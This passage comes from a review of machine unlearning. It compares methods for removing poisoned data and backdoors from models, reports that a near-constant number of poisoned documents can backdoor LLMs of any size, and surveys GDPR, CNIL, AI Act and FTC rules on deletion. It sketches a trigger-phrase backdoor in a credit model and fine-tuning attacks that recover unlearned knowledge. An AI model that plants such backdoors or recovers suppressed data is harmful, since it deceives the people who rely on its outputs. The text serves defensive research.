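*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved on SSD with a steadier estimate of which weights matter and an automatic way to choose how strongly to shrink them. Averaged over tests in which different shares of the poisoned data had been identified, its method restored the correct answer for 93.7% of poisoned inputs, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. It reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for SSD.

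Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD could not remove planted noise even when they gave it every poisoned picture. As they increased SSD's strength, the model's accuracy began to fall while much of the noise remained detectable. They attribute the disagreement to their attacks being more adversarial. This explanation is not very convincing for the Gaussian noise, which is random and isn't designed to resist anything.

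A better explanation may be where the model stores the poison. A backdoor uses the same patch in every image, so a few weights can link that patch with the wrong label. Goel and colleagues found support for this when they compared each weight's importance to the forget set with its importance to the remaining data. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 for the backdoor, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels. SSD shrinks weights with unusually high ratios. Gaussian noise is different in every image, so there may be no small group of weights to shrink. If this is right, both sides' results can be correct, and SSD is a tool for removing shared patterns rather than a general method of unlearning.

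### Later attempts to remove poison

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, start from a single image that the model gets wrong and trace the error to the training examples responsible. They use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. They then change the image's label and distort the image, and look for training examples whose estimated influence drops sharply. Poisoned examples tend to lose their influence under nearly all such changes, while clean ones show no consistent pattern.

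With the same kind of targeted attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, the method found only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Retraining without the flagged images still reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 80.6% of the poison, the attack still succeeded every time, so a small part of the poison evidently caused nearly all of its effect. However, only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, so the method also discarded roughly 2,800 clean images.

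Li and colleagues conclude that this attack is easier to undo than Pawelczyk and colleagues had suggested. Their retraining results don't directly support this conclusion, because Pawelczyk and colleagues also treat retraining as effective. Their fine-tuning results challenge the earlier paper more directly. Fine-tuning all layers on the remaining data worked about as well as retraining, whereas gradient descent, essentially the same procedure, failed in the earlier paper. Differences in the learning rate, the amount of fine-tuning or the examples removed could explain the conflicting results. SSD and SCRUB also removed the poison in Li and colleagues' experiments, but greatly reduced accuracy.

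Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) make a broader comparison in *MUBox*, covering 23 methods, including retraining. They poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave each method all the poisoned images to unlearn. Against a simple backdoor, a patch in the corner of an image, all but five methods kept accuracy high and made the attack largely ineffective. Results for flipped labels were erratic. For example, ℓ1-sparsity failed to unlearn 2,500 flipped labels but gave the best balance of accuracy and unlearning with 5,000. Success against the simple backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how a method will handle other kinds of poison.

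Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, try to explain this variation by how much of the corrupted data the developer has found and how much the corrupted examples have in common, which they call regularity. Regularity is low for random wrong labels and high for a repeated trigger. Potion does well on triggers but badly damages the model when the labels are random, which fits the idea that it depends on finding a few responsible weights.

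REM first adds new, untrained neurons to the network and uses an existing method to remove the known corruption from the original neurons. It then trains on all the data again to restore the accuracy lost in that step. During this training, all the known corrupted examples pass through the same group of new neurons, so that these neurons, rather than the original ones, can learn the corruption. Finally, REM discards the new neurons, in the hope of also removing undiscovered corruption that the training would otherwise put back into the original network.

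Schoepf and colleagues scored each method by multiplying its accuracy on corrupted inputs by its accuracy on clean ones, averaged over three levels of regularity and ten discovery rates. On CIFAR-10, REM scored 73.4, gradient ascent 55.5, retraining 48.5 and SCRUB 42.7. Gradient ascent's score is surprisingly high given its record elsewhere. It uses only the forget set, so it does not relearn the undiscovered corruption, but it failed completely on some tasks, which can't be seen from the average. REM had no such failures, though the experiments covered only small image classifiers and did not include Gaussian noise or the targeted attack, the tests that the earlier methods failed.

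All these methods need someone to find at least part of the poison or notice its effects, which may become harder as training sets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same across these models, and smaller experiments showed the same pattern for fine-tuning. The same number of documents makes up a share of the largest training set that is more than forty times smaller than its share of the smallest, so a developer who inspects a random sample is much less likely to find one.

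## What deletion law and safety rules can ask of unlearning

Whether a leftover trace matters depends on what people want from unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) separates two goals that are often both called unlearning. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model, while suppression keeps particular content out of its outputs. Seth Neel is among the paper's many authors, who include computer scientists and lawyers.

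Removing information from a model and suppressing it in outputs are separate goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) use Spiderman as an example in the first version of their paper. A developer could retrain an image model without any pictures of Spiderman, and it might still draw something very like him, because generative models combine what they have learned in new ways and users can describe him in the prompt. A filter that blocks every picture of Spiderman doesn't change the model's weights. Removal also works only on identifiable pieces of training data. Nobody can list all the examples that taught a model how to make a toxic molecule, so there is no clear forget set to leave out when retraining.

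Cooper and colleagues conclude that removal is often neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling outputs, and that suppression may be the better aim. They make an exception for illegal material such as child sexual abuse images, where removal may be necessary, though not sufficient.

In-context unlearning is a form of suppression, because the prompt changes the model's answers but does not change the weights. Unlike most forms of suppression, it is meant to produce the answer a retrained model would give rather than block an answer.

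### What deletion law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". It applies, for example, when someone withdraws the consent that a firm relied on, or when the firm processed the data unlawfully. The article has exceptions. It clearly covers Alice's row in the lender's database, but it does not mention trained models. Cooper and colleagues note that whether it also covers the model is still under debate, though machine learning researchers often assume that it does.

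Article 17 is still in force in December 2026, but EU lawmakers are working on amendments to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88 bis would explicitly let firms develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. If the change passes, more people in Alice's position may have no consent to withdraw and would have to object instead, which a firm can resist if it has compelling reasons. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data.

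That definition determines whether the right applies to the model at all. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators should judge this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. They may demand more testing for a public model than for one that only a firm's employees can use.

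If the lender's model passes this test, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and deleting Alice's row from the database is probably enough. If the model fails, her rights extend to it. Using a prompt to hide her data is unlikely to change the result, because the assessment must also cover direct access to the model.

The EDPB's opinion lists output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" as extra safeguards that can help a firm justify its legitimate interest, but doesn't treat them as a way to satisfy Article 17. It leaves open whether suppression is ever enough for an ordinary erasure request. Where a firm trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model. The regulator has to weigh cost and feasibility, and can consider whether retraining would fix the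 problem.

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), from France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, describes retraining as the most effective response when a model is not anonymous. A firm normally has one month to respond to a request, or three in complex cases, so it may collect requests and retrain periodically. If it cannot retrain in time, it can use filters until the next training run. If retraining would be disproportionate, it can use filters for longer, provided it shows that they are effective and that users can't get around them.

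Two of the CNIL's examples show how it would weigh a request. In one, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that accurately describes their public role. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, a model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a private person's claim, and the firm must in principle offer a solution. Alice's case is much closer to the second, although nobody has shown that the lender's model reveals her finances. The CNIL also warns that if unlearning techniques improve, firms may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

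California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. This brings some models within reach of the state's deletion right, but the law does not specify how a business should delete information from them. Because the wording concerns outputs, a firm could argue that a system that no longer produces the information no longer contains it. A critic could respond that the system is still capable of outputting the information if a user can extract it by getting past a filter. AB 1008 therefore leaves open whether a business must remove the information or can just suppress it. The law would also do little for Alice, since much of a lender's customer data falls under federal financial privacy law instead.

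The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy models, the most drastic form of removal. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, describes the FTC's settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had built facial recognition models on pictures it kept unlawfully. The 2021 order required the company to delete the pictures and "any models or algorithms" it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement required Kurbo, a weight-management service, to destroy models built on children's data. Suppression would not have satisfied either order. But both orders punished particular companies for unlawful data collection, and they don't establish that a lawful lender must destroy its model whenever a customer leaves.

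### Answering Alice with a prompt

Suppose the lender answers Alice's erasure request with an ICUL prompt, which means keeping her row.

The best argument for accepting this is proportionality. Hutson and colleagues want the remedy to match the harm, and they consider destroying a model over one person among thousands extreme. They think regulators might accept reasonable efforts with the best available methods, even if a small chance of a leak remains. Alice's row is one of many, and its trace in the model may be faint. The lender could add the prompt the same day, retrain within the GDPR's three-month maximum, and then delete both the prompt and the row. ICUL's designers also intended it as a temporary patch.

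Hutson and colleagues nevertheless do not count suppression as deletion, because it lowers the risk of exposure but leaves the information in the weights. Instructions in a prompt are especially fragile, because users can often find wording that overrides them. The authors would let regulators order filters when retraining is disproportionate, but the order should state that the filters satisfy a duty to control outputs, not a duty to delete. They recommend several layers, with exact methods for legally important deletions and filters for everyday protection.

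Erasing Alice's row from a database is the easy part of her request, but ICUL, unlike most filters, prevents the lender from doing it because the prompt uses her data. If the model turns out to be anonymous, the lender did not need to change the model's behaviour at all, and the prompt meant to protect Alice keeps her data in use.

The lender could reply that it keeps the row only to honour Alice's request, and firms do often need a list of people they must leave alone. The CNIL accepts such blacklists as a fallback, although it prefers general rules that stop a system from producing anyone's personal data. But a blacklist needs very little information. The lender could store a scrambled version of Alice's name and refuse to run the model on any record that matches it. ICUL also needs her net worth, her zip code and a credit score that the lender knows to be false. This is hard to reconcile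 with the GDPR's principles that firms should keep as little personal data as possible and keep it accurate. Another law may require the lender to retain loan records, which Article 17 allows, but that would justify keeping them in a locked archive, not using them in a prompt.

The CNIL also tells firms to check whether a blacklist changes the outputs in a way that reveals who is on it. ICUL carries this risk too, since the forgotten review was easier to detect when the prompt had too few correct examples.

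An ICUL prompt alone is therefore not a good answer to an erasure request. It is easier to defend as a temporary measure with a fixed end date, but the lender would still have to explain why a filter that stores less would not be enough.

### What safety rules ask about poisoned data

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data. This is relevant to the lender because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

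The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed it. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

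A developer could try to meet Article 15 by retraining, by unlearning the poisoned examples or by blocking the inputs that trigger the attack. The article does not mention unlearning or require developers to remove every trace of poison from the weights. With any of these methods, the developer needs evidence that the attack no longer works, and passing a membership test provides very little.

One reason is that the test checks only the model's confidence on the rows it was meant to unlearn. An attacker could slip rows into the lender's data that teach the model to give a positive score to any application containing a certain odd phrase. After unlearning, the model may show no unusual confidence on those rows and still approve a new application that contains the phrase.

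The test may also be too weak to detect much even where it does look. In the SQuAD experiment described earlier, the membership test caught 2.41% of training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of others. Take one record and assume an even chance that a trace of this strength remains. The test would miss the trace 97.59% of the time, and would correctly pass a clean record 99% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the trace remains is

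0.9759 / (0.9759 + 0.99) ≈ 0.496

so it has fallen from 50% to 49.6%. A test that combines many records can do better. For poison, the more useful check is to run the attack itself or, if the developer doesn't know the attack, to try the unlearning method on planted noise, as Pawelczyk and colleagues did.

Suppression can also fail for dangerous knowledge, because an attacker may be able to recover it by fine-tuning the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave a simulated attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have unlearned. The attacker fine-tuned the model on those facts, then tested it on other unlearned facts that couldn't be guessed from them. Correct answers would mean that those other facts were still in the model's weights. Fine-tuning often recovered much of the knowledge learned in pretraining,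 the original large-scale training.

Deeb and Roger later made a partial correction, reporting that unlearning did appear to remove one set of facts the model had learned during fine-tuning. This is mildly encouraging for the lender, whose customer records also entered the model through fine-tuning. It is less encouraging for developers who want to release a model's weights after unlearning hazardous biology, because that knowledge usually comes from pretraining and anyone with the weights can fine-tune them. It also means that tests on newly taught facts, which are convenient for researchers, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

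### What could support a stronger claim

Since tests on a finished model can miss so much, a firm can better support a claim of unlearning by showing how it produced the model. Hutson and colleagues cite Thudi and colleagues, who conclude that the only such claim an auditor can check is that the firm ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

Retraining is the simplest such procedure, and its main drawback is the computing time it takes. Hutson and colleagues report that the original training of one seven-billion-parameter model took 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The lender would have to repeat only its fine-tuning, provided Alice's row was never in the training data of the general-purpose model it started from. Retraining does not change any copies of the old model, or any smaller models that other firms may have trained on its outputs. Retraining to remove poisoned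 data also requires finding that data first.

A firm can make retraining faster by planning for it, as with SISA. ARCANE, a similar scheme that Hutson and colleagues describe, trains a separate small network for each class of data. On image collections, this cut the time for a deletion from nearly 45 minutes to about three, while accuracy on the other classes fell by less than a percentage point. The firm must keep track of which records trained each network. If retraining always gives the same result from the same data, an auditor can repeat it to check the deletion, but this also helps an attacker who compares the old model with the new one.

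Provable methods avoid retraining, but many cover only convex problems such as logistic regression. For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues developed a formula that adjusts the weights after a deletion, and they add random noise during training to hide any small remaining error. This guarantees that nobody can reliably tell the adjusted model from one trained without the record. The guarantee doesn't extend to large neural networks, but a lender may not need a large network to score short rows of financial data. Logistic regression is a standard tool for credit scoring, and choosing it could make deletion much easier to prove.

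Firms that want a language model can keep deletable data out of its weights. In *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, Muresanu and colleagues (2025) put customer records in the prompt as worked examples instead of fine-tuning on them. They choose the examples by grouping similar records and rounding off the centre of each group, so deleting one record usually leaves the selection unchanged. If Alice's row is in the prompt, the firm removes it and selects a replacement. ICUL does almost the reverse, adding her row to the prompt when she asks for its deletion.

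Muresanu and colleagues found that the approach performed about as well as fine-tuning and needed far less computation to delete data. But its longer prompts require more computation for every query, so the total depends on how many queries the firm runs between deletions. There is also a risk that someone will extract customers' rows from the prompt. The method gives exact deletion only for data that was never in the underlying model's training set.

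Datamodel matching takes another route and tries to predict what retraining would do. Georgiev and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Neel, present it in *Attribute-to-Delete*. They first estimate how much each training example i affects the model's output on an input x, and call this effect β_i(x). If f(x) is the current output, the predicted output after retraining without the forget set F is

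f(x) − Σ β_i(x)

where the sum runs over the examples in F. They then fine-tune the model until its outputs match these predictions. Unlike gradient ascent, the method has a target to stop at, so it is less likely to push the model too far.

In tests on image classifiers, datamodel matching came closer to retrained models than earlier approximate methods did. The most accurate estimates of β require training many models on different subsets of the data. A firm can do this once and reuse the estimates for later requests, but for a large language model even one round would be prohibitively expensive. The formula also assumes that the effects of separate examples roughly add up, which is doubtful for a backdoor, because the model learns the same pattern from many poisoned examples and removing most of them may change very little. Because the method matches outputs, its success is evidence about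 the model's behavior, which may not satisfy a regulator who wants to know what someone could extract from the weights.
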